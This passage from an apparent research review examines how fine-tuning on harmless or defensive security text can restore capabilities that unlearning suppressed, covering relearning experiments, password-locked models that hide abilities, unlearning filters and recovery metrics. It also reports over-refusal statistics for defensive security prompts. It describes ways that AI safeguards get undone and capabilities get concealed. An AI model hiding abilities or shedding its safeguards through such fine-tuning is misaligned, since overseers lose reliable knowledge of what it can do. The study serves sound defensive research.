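Hu and colleagues also used an artificial test to see how closely fine-tuning data must relate to unlearned material to restore it. They trained Llama-2-7b to memorise long lists of common first names that included the pair "Anthony Mark", then made it unlearn the male names. Next, they fine-tuned it on lists that stopped at "Anthony" and so did not include "Mark". When the pair had occurred seven times in the original lists, the model produced it on every test prompt after 17 fine-tuning steps. With three occurrences it did so 23% of the time, and with one occurrence never. Unlearning had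 made each name less likely without removing the association between them, so relearning "Anthony" also restored "Mark". Fine-tuning on lists of women's names, which never mention Anthony, still recovered the pair 20% of the time, compared with 9% for fine-tuning on gibberish.

### Similar form or similar topic

Lists of women's names have the same layout as the forgotten lists but none of their content. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) argue that this kind of resemblance, which they call syntactic similarity, restores forgotten content more than a shared topic does.

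Yoon and colleagues began by re-examining BLUR, a benchmark in which Hu and others had found that models recovered more when the fine-tuning data was closer in topic to the unlearned material. The datasets differed in size, so one pass through a larger dataset gave the model more training updates. Recovery also rises and falls during training, so a score taken at the end of a pass can miss the peak. Yoon and colleagues gave every dataset the same number of steps and reported its best score at any step. Most of the advantage of close topics disappeared. For Harry Potter trivia, "Lorem ipsum" filler restored about as much as passages about Harry Potter did. Reporting the best step makes sense if the worry is an attacker who can check progress during training, but it also overstates recovery from weak datasets, whose peaks may be partly noise.

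Their main experiment separates form from topic more cleanly. Llama-2-7b-chat, fine-tuned on the 200 invented authors, had to unlearn ten of them. The test questions gave an author's birthplace and date of birth and asked for the full name. Yoon and colleagues then prepared two harmless datasets:

- Same topic: other questions about the same ten authors, such as where they were born or which awards they had won.
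- Same form: questions that give a birthplace and birth date and ask for a full name, but about authors the model was supposed to remember.

They measured similarity of form as 1 − d / (length of the longer sentence), where d is the number of single-character edits needed to turn one sentence into the other. Identical sentences score 1. The same-form questions averaged 0.45 against the forgotten ones, and the same-topic questions averaged 0.23. The same-form questions were also closer on two other measures, which were based on grammar rather than letters.

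In one comparison, fine-tuning on same-topic data recovered no names after 11, 23, 35 or 47 steps, while fine-tuning on same-form data recovered 20%, 80%, 70% and 70%. The pattern held for gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB. With ten authors, though, a single name changes the rate by about ten points. A never-exposed reference model recovered no names from either dataset.

If anything, the set-up favoured the same-topic data, because it contained the missing names. For example, it included a question about where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born, while the test was to name the author born in Kuwait City on a certain date. Recovery came from the same-form data, which contained only other people's names.

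Yoon and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence about why, the first from gradients. The gradient of a text is the direction in which training on it would push the model's weights. Two gradients can be compared by cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. In the unlearned model, the same-form questions had a gradient much closer to that of the forgotten questions than the same-topic questions did. Training on harmless questions of the same form therefore had much of the effect that training on the forgotten questions would have had. The model's internal activations on the same-form questions were also closer to its activations on the forgotten questions.

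The other evidence is that unlearning had mostly suppressed the model's ability to begin its answers. A typical answer has a template ("The full name of the author is") and a keyword, the name. As unlearning went on, the model's loss rose faster on the template than on the name. When Yoon and colleagues supplied the template, the unlearned model gave the right name about 90% of the time. Fine-tuning on questions about other authors taught the model to begin such answers again.

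The result suggests paraphrasing the questions to be forgotten in many ways before unlearning, so that there is no single template to suppress. Yoon and colleagues used GPT-4o to paraphrase them. After 50 steps of unlearning on the varied questions, fine-tuning on same-form data recovered no names, and supplying the template no longer worked. Unlearning on the varied questions also did less damage to the model's knowledge of the other 190 authors.

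Two further tests used knowledge that the models had learned in their original training. In one, Llama-2-7b unlearned Harry Potter trivia. Fine-tuning it on passages about Harry Potter restored little, even though the passages gave full or partial answers to five of the ten test questions. Fine-tuning it on trivia about other fictional worlds, such as Frodo Baggins's birthday, brought the answers back to about their original quality.

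The other test used only the biology part of WMDP. Zephyr-7B unlearned the forget set, and the target was a few paragraphs from a review of ACE, an enzyme that helps regulate blood pressure. Yoon and colleagues replaced the facts in the key sentences with nonsense, so that the enzyme's relatives became a family of stalactites. About 24 steps of training on this text almost fully restored the model's answers. Nonsense questions and answers modelled on the test questions did much less, which suggests that resemblance to the forgotten documents matters, not resemblance to the test. However, the rewritten sentences still named ACE, so this comparison does not fully separate form from topic.

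The German background text is hard to fit into this account because it restored almost as much as English background text did, despite having little character-level similarity to the English documents that Hu and colleagues had unlearned. The invented-author questions are also unusually uniform, which gives unlearning an obvious template to suppress. Form probably matters more when the forgotten documents all follow one pattern, and topic matters more when they are ordinary prose.

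### Forgotten photographs

*From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) uses image classifiers small enough to retrain from scratch without the forget set, which gives an exact reference model that never saw that data. The main model had about 11 million weights and learned to sort 50,000 small photographs into ten classes, including airplanes. The forget set was 500 airplane photographs.

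They chose atypical airplanes because a model will classify an ordinary airplane photograph correctly even if it was never trained on it, so unlearning that photograph makes no visible difference. A reference model that was never trained on the 500 atypical photographs classified slightly less than half of them correctly. A successfully unlearned model should get the same score, and several unlearning methods came close to it.

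Siddiqui and colleagues then fine-tuned the unlearned models for ten passes through the retain set, which contained none of the 500 forgotten photographs. For some methods, accuracy on those photographs rose from around 50% to nearly 100%. These methods included SCRUB, random relabelling (which assigns the forgotten photographs random classes) and Circuit Breakers, which acts on a model's representations much as RMU does. The reference model stayed at about 50% after the same fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on the retain set evidently does not enable a model to recognise the forgotten photographs, so the unlearned models must still have held information about them.

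A standard privacy test, designed to detect whether a model was trained on a given image, had missed this, doing little better than chance on nearly all the unlearned models. TAR resisted attacks well when Tamirisa and colleagues tested it in language models, but it added no resistance here.

Recovery also depended on the photographs used for fine-tuning. It was weaker when Siddiqui and colleagues replaced the retain set with photographs the model had never seen. Fine-tuning on familiar training data seems to be especially effective at returning a model to its earlier state.

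They then looked for properties of the weights that would predict which models recover, and found two candidates. One is the distance between the original and unlearned weights, measured as the square root of the sum of squared differences. The unlearning methods whose effects were easiest to reverse had barely changed the weights, while the more resistant methods had changed them more.

The other candidate comes from averaging the weights of the original and unlearned models in varying proportions and measuring the accuracy of each blend. If accuracy stays high in every blend, both models lie in the same valley of the loss landscape, where lower points mean better predictions. The model unlearned with SCRUB was in the same valley as the original. Blends of the reference model and the original performed badly, so those two were in different valleys, even though they had started from the same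 random weights.

Siddiqui and colleagues turned these findings into three defences. One adds random noise to every weight and then repairs the model by training on the retain set. Another adds a term to the training objective that rewards distance from the original weights. A third tries to raise a barrier between the original and unlearned models by making the model midway between them perform badly. The first two worked much better than the third, which left the weights fairly close to their original values, so distance predicted resistance to recovery better than the barrier did.

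After one pass of unlearning with the noise method, the retain-set attack raised the model's accuracy on the forgotten photographs from 43.5% to 61%, so some trace of the photographs probably survived. The noise method still did better than continuing to train on the retain set while shrinking the weights. With that method, accuracy after the attack was 99.99% when unlearning ran for one pass and 66% when it ran for a hundred.

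The noise also lowered general accuracy, which was 90.1% on new photographs after the attack, compared with 93.7% for the weaker method. Siddiqui and colleagues found throughout that the best-defended models were the least accurate. The defence that rewards distance also failed on a larger network when they reused its old settings. Some other defences flatten the loss landscape around the unlearned model instead of changing the distance.

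The reference model did not recover here, but it can in other settings. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) tested relearning in models of knowledge graphs, which are networks of linked facts, and the model retrained without the forgotten facts also recovered under the same fine-tuning. Facts in such a network can often be inferred from their neighbours, whereas a model can't learn about an odd airplane photograph from ordinary ones. Security knowledge seems more like the linked facts than the photographs.

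### Why a small update is enough

A model with two weights, k and g, can show what goes wrong. The weight k holds the forgotten content, and g controls how strongly the model responds to texts of a certain form. The model gives the forgotten answer whenever k × g is at least 1. Its predictions on harmless texts of the same form depend only on g and are best when g = 1. The original training sets k = 2 and g = 1, so k × g = 2 and the model gives the forgotten answer.

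1. **Unlearning pushes k × g down.** Gradient ascent moves each weight in proportion to its effect on the output. A small change in g changes the product by k times as much, and a small change in k changes it by g times as much. At the start, g therefore has twice the effect of k, so a step that lowers k by 0.3 lowers g by 0.6. The weights are now k = 1.7 and g = 0.4, the product is 0.68, and the model no longer gives the answer. Yet k still has 85% of its original value.

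2. **Harmless training raises g.** Someone fine-tunes the model on new texts of the same form. The texts contain nothing about k. The model predicts them badly, because g is 0.4 when it should be 1, and a training step that closes half of this gap brings g to 0.7.

3. **The answer returns.** The product is now 1.7 × 0.7 = 1.19, which is above 1. A single step on data that never mentioned the answer has restored it. A second step takes g to 0.85 and the product to about 1.45.

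For a never-exposed model, k = 0, so the same fine-tuning raises g by the same amount but the product stays at 0 however long the training lasts. If an unlearned model is fine-tuned on text with the right topic but the wrong form, which raises k by 0.3 and leaves g unchanged, the product only reaches 2.0 × 0.4 = 0.8 and the model still fails. This is roughly the pattern that Yoon and colleagues found with the invented authors. Text that depends on neither weight leaves both unchanged.

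The general rule is about gradients. *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) derives what happens to the loss on forgotten text, L_f, after one training step on retained text, whose loss is L_r:

change in L_f ≈ −η ∇L_f · ∇L_r

Here η is the step size and ∇ denotes a gradient. If the two gradients point in broadly similar directions, their dot product is positive, and training on the harmless text also improves the model on the forgotten text. In the example, the harmless step moves the weights by (0, 0.3), while exactly undoing the unlearning would move them by (0.3, 0.6). The cosine similarity between these movements is 0.89, so the harmless step moves the weights in nearly the direction that would reverse the unlearning.

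The example assumes that unlearning mainly changes a weight that the model also uses for harmless text. Some theory supports this. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) uses a simplified, linear model of training to show that unlearning concentrates its changes in the directions that account for most of the variation in a model's representations of the forgotten text. Similar data varies along the same directions, so they are the easiest to restore.

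Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, observed the weights move back during fine-tuning. They trained two-layer networks, simple enough to read directly, to recognise logical clauses such as "inputs 3, 7, 9 and 0 are all on". They then erased one clause and fine-tuned the network only on the others. They counted the erased clause as recovered if the network detected it at least 80% of the time within 60 passes.

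Harmless fine-tuning restored the erased clause in 46% of runs after gradient ascent, and in 83% after a method that subtracts the weight change associated with learning the clause. Both methods had left the weights almost exactly parallel to the original ones. Fine-tuning never restored the clause after a third method, which trains a new network to imitate the original only on the other clauses. The new network's weights bore no resemblance to the original's.

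Kodama and colleagues also measured how much of the movement during fine-tuning ran along the same line as the movement during erasure. Averaged over their experiments, the share was between 91% and 100%, which random drift would not produce. The share alone does not show whether the networks moved back or further out, but the erased clauses did return, so most of the movement was presumably backwards. However, the networks are tiny, and a clause is much simpler than a skill.

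None of this explains why "Lorem ipsum" worked, since filler text has little in common with Harry Potter trivia. A likelier explanation is that unlearning left a block near the output, like the one Shone and Dunlap found, which almost any fine-tuning might weaken. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) describes neurons that come to suppress knowledge during unlearning, and further training can overwrite this suppression just as it can overwrite other things a model has learned.

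*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives a mathematical account of benign relearning, in which training on a related text can influence completions that contain the forgotten knowledge more than those that do not. The account applies only to knowledge that a model acquired through fine-tuning. Most of a model's security knowledge comes from its original training, and theory does not yet cover that case, which is the one that matters for exploitation.

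### Predictions for security text

What follows is prediction, since nobody has run these comparisons on security material.

The syntax result implies that the outcome depends on which documents the developer unlearned. Tamirisa and colleagues used capture-the-flag write-ups, which usually work through one problem from start to finish and mix commentary with commands and their output. If form drives recovery, other texts structured like write-ups should restore more than secure-coding guides, even guides about the same flaws. A clean test would use texts that have this structure but describe no attack, such as step-by-step accounts of installing difficult software. These should restore more of the forgotten skill than a chapter on checking message lengths if form drives recovery, and less if topic does.

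Patch diffs and advisories follow strict formats that are very different from a write-up's. If the form account is right, fine-tuning on them should restore little capability after unlearning on write-ups, and more if the developer had included diffs or advisories in the forget set. That would be somewhat reassuring for a security team that wants to fine-tune on old advisories. But it would be a problem for a company that screens fine-tuning data by subject, because the installation story would pass the screen. Yoon and colleagues raise the same concern about hosted fine-tuning services.

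There are reasons to expect a weaker effect here than in the experiment with invented authors. Thousands of write-ups by different people vary in style, and varying the forgotten text blocked recovery in that experiment. An exploit also doesn't consist of a set opening phrase followed by a one-word answer. Restoring the format might only produce a model that confidently describes attacks that don't work, so a test of this prediction would have to run the attacks.

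If language models behave like the image classifiers, however, old public advisories and patches should restore more than newly written ones about the same flaws, because the old ones were probably in most models' original training data and so are effectively part of the retain set. But the classifiers made ten passes through the entire retain set, while a security team's documents are a tiny fraction of what a language model has read. The team's fine-tuning should therefore have a much weaker effect, unless unlearning barely moved the weights. Before releasing the model, a developer can measure how far they moved.

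## What defensive security material teaches about attack

If fine-tuning restores a skill mainly when the new text resembles the forgotten text, then whether defensive material restores offensive capability depends largely on how much attack detail it contains. A document written to protect software can still contain a complete attack, because "defensive" describes only the writer's purpose.

The program copies network messages into a space for 100 characters without checking their length. Its vendor fixes the mistake, and a contest organiser later plants the same one in a practice program. The table shows what a reader learns about the missing check from four documents, starting with the one that contains the smallest part of an attack.

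| Document | What it gives outright | What a reader must infer | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure-coding guide | The rule (compare the length with the available space before copying), the reason for it, and a corrected example | Which programs break the rule | Any particular program, and everything an attacker does after the overflow |
| Advisory | The affected versions, the type of flaw, the condition (an overlong message from anyone on the network) and the worst outcome | Which lines are at fault, and how to build a message that reaches them | The code, and usually a working trigger |
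| Patch diff | The new line that rejects messages over 100 characters, its file and the code around it | That longer messages used to get through, and what they could damage | The affected versions, a trigger, and the way from a crash to control |
| Contest write-up | How the player noticed the missing check, found the addresses they needed, built the message and read the flag | How to adapt the attack to another program | Most of the complications of a large, hardened product |

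The order is a judgement about typical documents. Several experiments have measured how much an attacker gains from an advisory or a patch, but nobody appears to have measured this for secure-coding guides.

These experiments also differ from fine-tuning in that they give an agent a document about the specific flaw it is attacking. A model fine-tuned on last year's advisories will face other flaws, for which the facts in those advisories are useless. A way of reasoning might carry over, such as working back from a repair to the mistake behind it. The experiments therefore show how much of an attack a document contains, but not how much a model would learn by training on it.

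### Secure-coding guides

A reader can turn the rules in a secure coding guide into instructions for finding vulnerable code, even though the guide contains no attacks. For example, "compare the length before copying" becomes "look for copies with no length comparison before them". Attackers and reviewers repairing old code both invert the rule in this way.

Knowing what flaws look like is of limited help to an attacker. In one setting of CyberGym, Wang and colleagues gave an agent running on GPT-4.1 only the unrepaired code, with no description of the flaw, so it had to rely on this general knowledge. It triggered the intended flaw in 3.5% of cases. The figure understates what the agent could find, because crashes caused by other flaws in the same program didn't count, and models have improved a great deal since. But it is a reasonable baseline for documents that give more detail.

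A guide's rules apply to every program, while an advisory mostly contains facts about one. A guide could therefore teach a model more about attacking new software than an advisory would, even though the guide describes less of any particular attack.

### Advisories

In CyberGym's main setting, the agent also receives a text description with a median length of 24 words. The description raised GPT-4.1's success rate from 3.5% to about 9.4%, or 141 of the 1,507 flaws.

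The descriptions were probably more helpful than many real advisories, because vendors often publish less detail. Wang and colleagues had a language model rewrite the developers' own notes on each repair, and they dropped cases where the notes didn't give enough information, such as the flaw's approximate location and cause.

In one successful attempt, the description named the faulty function in a program that reads MNG image files and gave the condition for the flaw, which was that one type of block in the file had to be shorter than five bytes. The agent found the rest in the project's files. It searched the code for the function, worked out the layout of the block, and found a sample image among the test files. It then edited a copy of the image until the program read memory it should not have and crashed.

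A programmer with a customer's bug report would follow much the same sequence, and unlearning is supposed to leave this ability intact. For flaws like this one, an unlearned model could probably get from the advisory to the crash with no offensive skill. If it did so after defensive fine-tuning, that wouldn't show that the fine-tuning had restored anything forgotten.

### Patch diffs

A diff that fixes a vulnerability leads a reader almost straight to the flaw, even if it doesn't mention an attack. The median CyberGym project has 387,491 lines of code, and the median repair changes seven lines in a single file, usually by adding a check on a boundary or a value. Wang and colleagues found that the agent succeeded much more often when it received a record of the crash, the diff and the repaired code along with the description. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction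 Tasks* (2026) uses only the descriptions because the crash record and the fix each reveal part of the solution.

*PoCEvolve* (2026), which generates proofs of concept from repairs, includes a study of published vulnerabilities and finds that the repair is often the only information available to attackers.

*CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of what a repair gives an attacker. In each of its 100 tasks, drawn from 53 projects, an agent received two compiled versions of a program, one with the flaw and one with the repair, but no source code or description. Compiling a program removes most of what makes it readable, including comments and the programmers' names for things, so the agent first had to reconstruct what the code does and then find what changed. A flaw counted as recovered if the agent's input triggered it only in the old version, and as exploited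 if the agent used it to read a protected secret from a running copy of the program.

| Agent | Recovered the flaw | Exploited it |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 | 88% | 20% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 | 85% | 6% |
| Kimi Code with Kimi K3 | 64% | 0% |

All three agents had the repaired version for every task, so the gap between the two columns roughly measures how much work remains after a repair reveals the flaw. Kimi K3 recovered 64 flaws and exploited none. Many failed attempts reproduced a crash but never turned it into anything an attacker could use.

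The repair did help with exploitation, though. On a subset of 20 tasks, Codex exploited two (10%) without the repaired version and five (25%) with it, too few to put much weight on the size of the effect. An audit of the agents' steps gives a plausible reason for the improvement. Sometimes the repair pointed directly to a flaw worth exploiting, and sometimes it helped the agent drop an unpromising flaw and look for another. The conditions were also fairly easy. When Wijayadi and colleagues switched on standard protections, Codex repeated only two of its 20 earlier successes.

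Many diffs give an attacker nothing to exploit. *Patch2Vuln* (2026), which studies security updates to Linux systems, calls patches unusually informative but notes that many only add hard-to-trigger limits or precautionary checks. A diff also shows only what the developer understood at the time. Wang and colleagues found 18 past repairs that had not fully fixed their flaws.

A model fine-tuned on a large collection of diffs would probably learn to recognise a missing check and write it. Recognising the missing check is the first part of an attack. It corresponds to the bottom of the ExploitBench ladder, where Lee and Brumley call the task mostly patch reading. The diffs contain no examples of the later steps, so a model that got better at those steps after training on diffs alone would not have learned them by example.

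### Contest write-ups

Write-ups contain the later steps of an attack, because a player has to complete it to get the flag. A write-up of the overlong-message attack would explain how the player got past each obstacle between the crash and the flag, and often why their first ideas failed.

People write and read these accounts to learn, and they do learn. *Beyond the Flag* (2026), a review of research on contests in schools, cites a study of picoCTF, a contest for high-school students. Many participants learned to forge cookies, the small pieces of data a website uses to recognise a visitor. A notable number carried out return-oriented programming, an attack that strings together fragments of a program's own code. Schools run these contests to train future defenders by having them practise attacks.

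A recovery experiment that used write-ups would not show benign relearning in the strict sense, even if none of the write-ups had been in the forget set. Two write-ups about overlong messages share most of their steps, so a model that got better at exploitation could have learned those steps from the write-ups instead of recovering what it had unlearned.

The same experiment could still matter to a company that offers fine-tuning. A customer can truthfully call an uploaded folder of write-ups course material, and the company still has to judge the contents.

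### Ranking by content

Companies face a similar decision when a user asks a model for security help. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, argue that a model should decide by the technical substance of a request and ignore the user's stated reason. When they tested two requests for identical actions with different opening words, three leading models refused one and complied with the other.

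Part of their framework is a four-step scale for how much of an attack an answer would carry out. Their examples build on one another:

- **None or almost none:** check a private codebase for syntax errors.
- **Minimal:** check it for common security vulnerabilities.
- **Meaningful:** check it, and write an exploit for any vulnerability found.
- **Full or near-full:** do all of that, then find targets on the internet and attack them.

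Linder and colleagues used their scale to rate requests, but it also works reasonably well for documents. A secure-coding guide belongs between the first two steps. An advisory rates as minimal. A diff does too, though close to the top of that step because it gives most of the information needed to locate the flaw. A write-up rates as at least meaningful because it contains the main technical work, and for the practice program itself it is the full attack. The largest jump is between the diff and the write-up, which is consistent with the gap between recovering and exploiting flaws in CyberBinGym.

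Ranking by vocabulary would be much less useful, because defenders often use attackers' words. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examines 2,390 conversations in which every prompt came from an authorised defensive competition. Models refused 30.5% of the prompts that contained words such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", and 11.2% of prompts that meant the same thing without them. These results concern refusals, which may depend on wording much more than knowledge does. But an unlearning method that reacts to the wording of security text would presumably react to much defensive text too.

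The ranking by content is also imperfect because documents within each kind vary enormously. CyberGym's descriptions go up to 158 words, more than six times the median, and its repairs go up to 3,456 lines in 40 files. CyberBinGym, which deliberately favours complicated cases, has a median of 1,003 changed lines across about 30 files, so the line that matters may be hard to spot. A diff that comes with a test file reproducing the crash contains a proof of concept. Zhang and colleagues describe Cybench's contest tasks as ranging from toy puzzles, such as guessing a simple password, to accurate simulations of professional hacking. A write-up of a toy puzzle may contain less of an attack than a detailed advisory.

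Linder and colleagues warn that many requests that each contribute little can add up to a serious attack. Likewise, a collection that holds the advisory, the diff and the crash test for the same flaw contains more information about it than any one of them. The ranking is a sensible starting guess for an unexamined document, but anyone running an experiment should rate the actual documents, both individually and as a collection.

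A more radical criticism is that the attack content of a text matters less than who reads it. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues that removing explicit exploit examples from training data doesn't remove the ability to attack, because many attacks come from reasoning about how a system works and don't depend on memorised exploits. It is a position paper in favour of building offensive agents and has no experiment of its own on this point. The image-file example supports the argument as far as the crash, since the agent filled the gap in the description with ordinary programming. The argument has less support for the steps after the crash, because agents with excellent programming skills failed to exploit most of the flaws they had recovered.

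If Zhuo and colleagues are right, there is also less reason to think defensive text is especially useful for restoring offensive capability. A model that works out attacks by reasoning could benefit about as much from a good book on operating systems as from security advisories.

### Where researchers have drawn the line

Anyone who uses unlearning to remove cyber skills from a model has to draw this boundary in the training data. Li and colleagues drew it at procedural detail. They had a language model score each candidate passage for the forget set from 0 to 10 and kept only those that scored 9 or more. They instructed the scoring model to reject text that was merely about offensive security, including textbooks, unless the text had enough detail for a reader to carry out an operation.

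By this test, most write-ups belong in the forget set, but typical guides and advisories don't. A plain diff probably doesn't either, because it contains no instructions. But the retain set that Li and colleagues collected didn't cover guides, advisories or diffs, because all six of its search terms were general computing subjects, such as databases and web development, and none was about security.

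RMU badly damaged the knowledge in that gap, and not only in Zephyr-7B. In two other models, it hurt introductory security knowledge far more than general computing knowledge. Yi-34B, a larger model, fell from 84% to 46% on MMLU's computer-security questions and from 63% to 57% on college computer science. Mixtral-8x7B fell from 80% to 58% on security but rose from 64% to 67% on computer science.

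This is some of the best support for the third premise, that defensive material is close to what was forgotten. If damaging one damages the other, the model probably processes both similarly, and training on defensive text should act on some of the same weights. But this infers the effects of repair from the effects of damage, and the damage may have another cause. RMU's retain set was Wikipedia text, so it had no examples of harmless security text to preserve, and Li and colleagues note that the method could not identify exactly what to keep.

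*Mark, Don't Erase* (Lee, Han and Yun, 2026) provides such examples. Its method, token inoculation, leaves hazardous knowledge in the model but ties the use of that knowledge to a marker, a special symbol that the company running the model controls.

1. **Marking.** The model goes through further training on a mixture of hazardous and ordinary text, with the marker in front of each hazardous sentence. It learns to associate the marker with that kind of content.
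2. **Branching.** The model then trains on hazardous questions in two versions. When the marker comes just before the answer, the answer is correct. When there is no marker, the response is a refusal.

In normal use the marker is absent, so the model refuses. An approved user can get the full ability from the same model because the company inserts the marker for them.

The method needs a rule for deciding which sentences are hazardous. For cybersecurity, Lee and colleagues split sentences from the cyber forget set into practical ones, about hands-on offensive operations, and non-practical ones, which discuss concepts or defence. They used keywords to find examples of each. A small language model converted every example into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the two averages, p for practical and n for non-practical, gave a direction:

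d = (p − n) / ‖p − n‖

A sentence s has the score e(s) · d, where e(s) is its own list of numbers, so sentences that more closely resemble the practical examples score higher. The 34.9% of sentences that scored above 0.20 got the marker, even though Li and colleagues had already filtered this material for detailed offensive procedure. Attack documents evidently contain a lot of text that this method classes as harmless.

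The reverse problem is more serious for defensive material. The keywords for practical sentences include common programming functions that reserve or copy memory, the phrase "buffer overflow", and CVE identifiers, which are catalogue numbers for known vulnerabilities. The diff for the overlong message would probably match because it contains a memory-copying function, and the advisory would match because it contains a CVE identifier and very likely the phrase "buffer overflow". Nobody has reported how such documents score on the final scale. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the score reflects closeness to hazardous topics and methods, not actual risk, and that it can mark harmless passages.

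They also had to change the training mixture for cybersecurity. In their biology experiments, Wikipedia text and general questions were enough to protect the model's other knowledge. For cybersecurity, they added 4,173 documents on topics closer to the subject and 2,979 harmless questions, 1,500 of them on defensive computer security. They reasoned that harmless security knowledge is so closely related to hazardous operations that the model would otherwise refuse to discuss it.

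Token inoculation cut the WMDP-cyber score of Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized open-weight model, from 49.5% to 10.9%. The model's score on MMLU's computer-security questions fell from 83.0% to 69.0%. In the same comparison, RMU, NPO and the other methods either left the WMDP-cyber score high or lowered scores on related subjects much more.

A score of 10.9% is well below the 25% expected from guessing, so the model was mostly refusing to answer, which counts as wrong. The method is designed to suppress knowledge, so the low score isn't evidence that any was lost. In biology, where Lee and colleagues report this check, inserting the marker brought the WMDP score back to 80.4%, slightly above the original 79.2%.

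Harmless and hazardous knowledge look harder to separate in security than in biology. The cyber model lost 14 points in computer security despite the extra data, while the biology model kept about 90% of its original score in virology, the nearest harmless subject, without any such data. But the cyber model also trained on 2,000 refusals, compared with 500 for the biology model, which could account for some of its loss.

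Lee and colleagues found that users could not unlock the model by typing the marker themselves, but they did not test adaptive attackers. Fine-tuning on defensive material looks like an obvious risk for this design because the model still has the capabilities that its refusals block. A security team that trains the model to discuss advisories rewards it for answering security questions without the marker, which is the opposite of what the second stage taught.

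The two projects also classify the same document differently. A plain patch diff would probably fail Li and colleagues' test for offensive procedure but might well pass Lee and colleagues' test for practical content. An experiment that reports recovery after training on "harmless" diffs would therefore mean little unless the experimenter had first scored them with the filter that produced the forget set. Recovery would count as benign relearning only if the diffs scored low, because diffs that scored as high as the forgotten text would be more of the same material.

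## Recovered skill and newly taught skill

Suppose a security team fine-tunes an unlearned model on patch diffs, after checking that the diffs would not have qualified for the forget set, and the model then completes more attacks than before. The check rules out the simplest explanation, that the team fed the forgotten text back in. Four others remain:

- The training uncovered a skill that unlearning had suppressed.
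- The diffs taught the model the skill.
- The model became better at programming, or at taking the test.
- The model stopped refusing to attack.

Several of these can be true at once, and the attack score alone can't separate them.

### How each cause raises the score

The clearest cases of uncovering come from models whose makers hid a skill on purpose. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to use certain abilities only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. Training on a few good demonstrations of a task, without the password, often fully restored the ability. It also revived abilities that were not demonstrated, including some locked with different passwords. This spread is a useful sign of uncovering, because a few demonstrations of one task rarely teach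 a model an unrelated one.

Fine-tuning can improve a model's exploit writing even when there is no hidden skill to recover. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs*, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on curated vulnerability data, and the quality of its draft exploits improved by more than 42.5%. The model had not been unlearned. A language model graded the drafts against a rubric, so the figure doesn't show how many would have worked.

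General ability matters because exploits are programs, and a better programmer may write better ones. The effect is hard to predict, though. *Feyospace-v1* (2026), an account of training models for security work, compares models that share a starting point and finds that coding-oriented training changed their capture-the-flag results by anything from a substantial loss to a clear gain, depending on whether the training data taught the kind of security reasoning the contests require. Scores will also depend on persistence if a test allows unlimited submissions. When asked for proofs of concept, the base model in *Feyospace-v1* kept resubmitting candidates and used the checker's verdicts to guide its search, while the trained model needed fewer submissions.

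Unlearning may damage a model's general ability, which gives later fine-tuning more room to improve it. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tested a public model that had unlearned hazardous biology with TAR. It scored 4.8% on school mathematics, against 74.4% for the original model, and 21.1% on a programming test, against 54.7%. It often produced nonsense. Almost any fine-tuning on good-quality text might repair some of that damage, and a model that can write working code again will also be better at writing exploits.

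Refusals also affect the score, because tests usually count a refusal as a failure. If a model refuses half the tasks and succeeds on 40% of those it attempts, it scores 20%. If it then stops refusing and its success rate stays the same, its score doubles to 40% although it has learned no new skill.

Defensive fine-tuning could easily restore unlearned offensive capability. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (2025) describes evidence that fine-tuning can break a model's safeguards even when the data contains nothing malicious. *CyberLLMInstruct* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned on imitation malicious security data scored up to 92.5% on a test of security knowledge, but also became more vulnerable to manipulation and more likely to disclose sensitive information. Yoon and colleagues found that models trained to refuse were far more vulnerable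 to fine-tuning on text of the same form than models that had gone through unlearning.

The unlearned model may also refuse less than the original before any fine-tuning. On one set of harmful requests, the TAR model that Qi and colleagues tested complied with 18.8% and the original with 4.3%. They suspect TAR partly overwrote the earlier refusal training.

### Recovery and excess recovery

The recovery fraction measures how much of the lost score came back:

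R = (A_f − A_u) / (A_0 − A_u)

Here A_0 is the original model's score, A_u is its score after unlearning, and A_f is the unlearned model's score after fine-tuning. R is 0 if fine-tuning did not change the score and 1 if it brought the score back to its original level. R can exceed 1. Some of the relearned models that Hu and colleagues tested wrote answers that scored higher than the original model's.

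In an invented example, a model completes 60% of a set of attacks, unlearning lowers this to 20%, and fine-tuning on defensive material raises it to 50%. Unlearning removed 40 points and fine-tuning restored 30, so R = 30/40 = 0.75.

That sounds like strong evidence of suppression, but R says nothing about the cause of the gain. A never-exposed reference model helps here because it has no suppressed offensive skill to uncover. Excess recovery is the unlearned model's gain minus the gain of such a reference after the same fine-tuning:

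E = (A_f − A_u) − (B_f − B_0)

B_0 and B_f are the reference's scores before and after fine-tuning. Suppose the reference in the example also starts at 20%. If it rises to 45%, it gains 25 points, and E = 30 − 25 = 5. Most of the improvement is then available to any similar model, even one that never had the skill. If the reference rises only to 24%, it gains 4 points, and E = 30 − 4 = 26. R is 0.75 in both cases.

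Siddiqui and colleagues apply the same idea to image classifiers. They count unlearning as successful if the unlearned model is no more accurate on the forgotten photographs than a model retrained without them, after both have trained on the same data.

In *UNO*, Mandal and Gottwald (2025) divide the unlearned model's gain by the reference model's gain instead of subtracting one from the other. They took image generators that had unlearned one class of picture, along with a reference generator trained only on the retain set, and trained each for 50 steps on 20 pictures from the forgotten class. On handwritten digits, most of the unlearned generators gained only 0.26 to 0.32 times as much as the reference. On photographs of celebrities, they gained 1.33 to 1.53 times as much, which suggests that information about the forgotten faces had survived. Each figure comes from a single run with 128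 generated images, so small differences mean little.

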